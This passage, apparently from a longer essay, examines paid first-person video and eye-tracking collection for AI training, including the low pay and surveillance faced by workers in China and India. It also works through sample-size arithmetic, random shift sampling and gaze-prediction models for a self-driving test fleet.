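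Workers on that platform also rent the camera, normally for about 39 yuan a day. Suppose someone records for four hours and the platform accepts 70% of the footage. At the basic rate they earn 56 yuan, or 17 yuan after rent, about 4 yuan per hour of recording. Data companies sell such footage for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, but they have to pay for equipment, labeling and rejected video out of that.

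In Bengaluru, Instawork recruited shopkeepers to wear iPhones on headbands. The shopkeepers told Kava that pay started at 300 rupees an hour and fell to about 200 within days, without warning. They had nothing in writing. Instawork said that contributors see the rate before accepting work and can have their data deleted, but none of the workers interviewed knew this about deletion. One tailor, who had been told that a robot might eventually do her job, said that it "doesn't feel okay" but that "we are getting paid for it now."

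The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) reports that workers in two Delhi garment factories received a carton of mango drink for wearing head cameras during a two-week trial. Some of them opened the cameras, played the memory cards on their phones and found that the cameras recorded their conversations. The startup Egolab.AI, which supplied the equipment, offered factory owners free reports on how workers spent their time. A sample report classed 51% of idle time as socializing and noted that workers had gathered near a particular colleague's camera.

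Egolab.AI's sales material described participation as voluntary, but workers said supervisors kept telling them to put the cameras back on. Workers still took the cameras off often enough to spoil the footage. A manager said nobody wore one for a full eight hours, and both factories dropped the trial.

Other factories have the same problem. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of Indian factory workers wear cameras and that many fear surveillance and losing their jobs. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, which summarizes a Guardian investigation, adds that factories were paid, while many workers did not fully know how companies would use or sell the footage.

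Paid recording can therefore reach a very large scale, but the people recording may give up control over their footage, their conversations and other people's privacy. The Bengaluru shopkeepers at least ran their own businesses and could stop recording. Safety drivers are more like the Delhi tailors, because the request would come from someone with power over their job. The Delhi trial can't show whether decent pay would have changed the tailors' minds, because nobody offered it.

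### How many interventions are enough?

Suppose a hidden cue is behind a share p of all interventions, and that each intervention is independent of the others. The chance that a company records n interventions without a single case of the cue is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one case, this has to be 5% or less:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If the cue prompts 1% of interventions, the formula gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, so the company needs 299 recorded interventions. At one intervention per 10 hours, that takes about 3,000 hours.

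The recording won't always show the cue, because the driver may have said nothing or the tracker may have lost track of the driver's eyes at the wrong moment. If the recording shows the cue half the time, only 0.5% of interventions produce a useful case, and the company needs 598 interventions.

| Share of interventions with the cue | Needed if always revealed | Hours | Needed if revealed half the time | Hours |
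|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 590 | 119 | 1,190 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 | 598 | 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 29,950 | 5,990 | 59,900 |

The hours needed depend heavily on how often drivers intervene. The total would fall by four fifths at one intervention every two hours, the rate assumed earlier for the fleet of 100. As the car improves and drivers intervene less often, each new cue takes longer to find.

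A single case may not convince anyone, since an engineer who hears "cyclist on the right" once could reasonably blame a driver's mistake. The company needs about 630 interventions for a 95% chance of at least three cases if the recording always reveals the cue, or about 1,260 if it does so half the time.

The assumption of independence is also optimistic. The 100 drivers could record 3,000 hours in four working days, but four days in July would include no icy roads and perhaps no school traffic. The recordings would then miss any cue that appears only in winter, however many interventions they included. Spreading the same hours over a year would cost no more and cover many more conditions.

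### Finding a cue and training on gaze

Engineers need only a few clear examples to discover that their car has trouble detecting cyclists in a certain position. Without collecting more gaze data, they can then move a sensor, or hire cyclists to ride past the car on a closed track until they understand the problem.

A network that learns from gaze needs more examples than an engineer, who can generalize from three. If it needed 1,000 examples of a cue behind 1% of interventions, the company would have to record 100,000 interventions. At one intervention per 10 hours, that would take a million hours, or all of the fleet's driving for five years. At the earlier estimate of €2.20 per recorded hour, the recordings would cost about €2.2 million before any analysis.

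The 1,000 is only an illustration. Banayeeanzade and colleagues could improve a simulated driver with just 71 minutes of gaze recordings because the simulator was simple and its images contained the relevant objects, but real streets vary far more. The robotics researcher Li Zhongyu told 易 that 100,000 hours of first-person video made by repeating one video adds hardly any useful information. A thousand mirror glances on the same 11-mile loop would likewise teach a network less than a thousand from different cities.

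### Simulators, sampled shifts and predicted gaze

In a simulator, a designer can show volunteers rare events on demand, such as a cyclist beside the car every few minutes, whereas a test fleet might wait weeks for one. The recordings also expose no passengers or pedestrians. In the braking study by Xia and colleagues, several people watched each clip, so the researchers could check whether they looked at the same danger. On the road there is usually only one safety driver, and the event can't be repeated for other viewers.

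Simulators are better for testing a suspected cue than for discovering an unknown one, because they contain only what their designers put there. Volunteers can't react to a van reflected in a shop window if nobody thought to include it. Replaying real video has a similar limitation, because someone watching footage from the car's front camera can't see a cyclist who appeared only in the mirror. Equipment can also change where people look, as Ishida and colleagues found with robot controls and headsets.

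Recording randomly chosen shifts still captures driving on real roads, with far less surveillance. The fleet's 100 drivers work 25,000 shifts a year. Recording 3% of them would cover 750 shifts, or 6,000 hours, and yield about 600 interventions at one per 10 hours. That is just enough to detect a cue that prompts 1% of interventions and shows up in the recordings half the time. Each driver would wear the tracker on seven or eight shifts a year instead of 250.

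The company would also probably need only five pairs of Neon glasses to record an average of three shifts per working day, which would cut the cost of glasses from €625,000 to about €31,000. Paying drivers an extra €5 per recorded hour would add only €30,000 a year. Complete shifts also include the uneventful driving that engineers need for comparison.

The company should draw the shifts at random within each route, season and time of day, rather than let managers choose them. Drivers who refuse would still skew the sample, and those who wear the glasses once every seven weeks may be more aware of them than daily wearers would be. Even so, random sampling loses very little compared with continuous recording if the purpose is to find cues. It is a poor substitute if the company wants to train on gaze, or to find a cue that explains only one intervention in a thousand.

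A gaze-prediction model trained on a small set of recordings can work well when the image contains the relevant information. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on the *Atari-HEAD* recordings and used its predictions to help a second network imitate the players. This raised game scores by 115% compared with imitation without gaze.

For raters, the evidence is less encouraging. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that people spent longer per word on answers that ended up rejected, though the difference was small, at 0.26 standard deviations for answers on which all the judges agreed. When they replaced the recorded gaze with predictions from a model trained on people reading ordinary sentences, the difference for the same answers shrank to 0.09 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. A company relying on the predictions would therefore have missed a real difference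 in how people read. However, the comparison involved only 107 pairs, and training the model on people judging answers might improve its predictions.

Predicted gaze can't include a glance at a cyclist the sensors missed, and it may also miss unusual cues that are in the image. The model is trained mostly on ordinary moments, when drivers look at the road ahead, so it can achieve a low average error by predicting that they always do. Xia and colleagues gave extra weight in training to frames where people's gaze differed most from the average. This helped their model detect pedestrians crossing the road who were visible in the video, but it can't make up for what the sensors missed.

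A prediction could still help analysts sort through recordings of real gaze. If the model predicts that a driver will look at the road, but the tracker shows a glance at a shop window just before the driver brakes, analysts have a reason to watch that clip first. Some mismatches will come from tracking errors or from a driver's passing interest in the shop window. With only 600 interventions a year, though, analysts could review them all in about 50 hours, at five minutes each.
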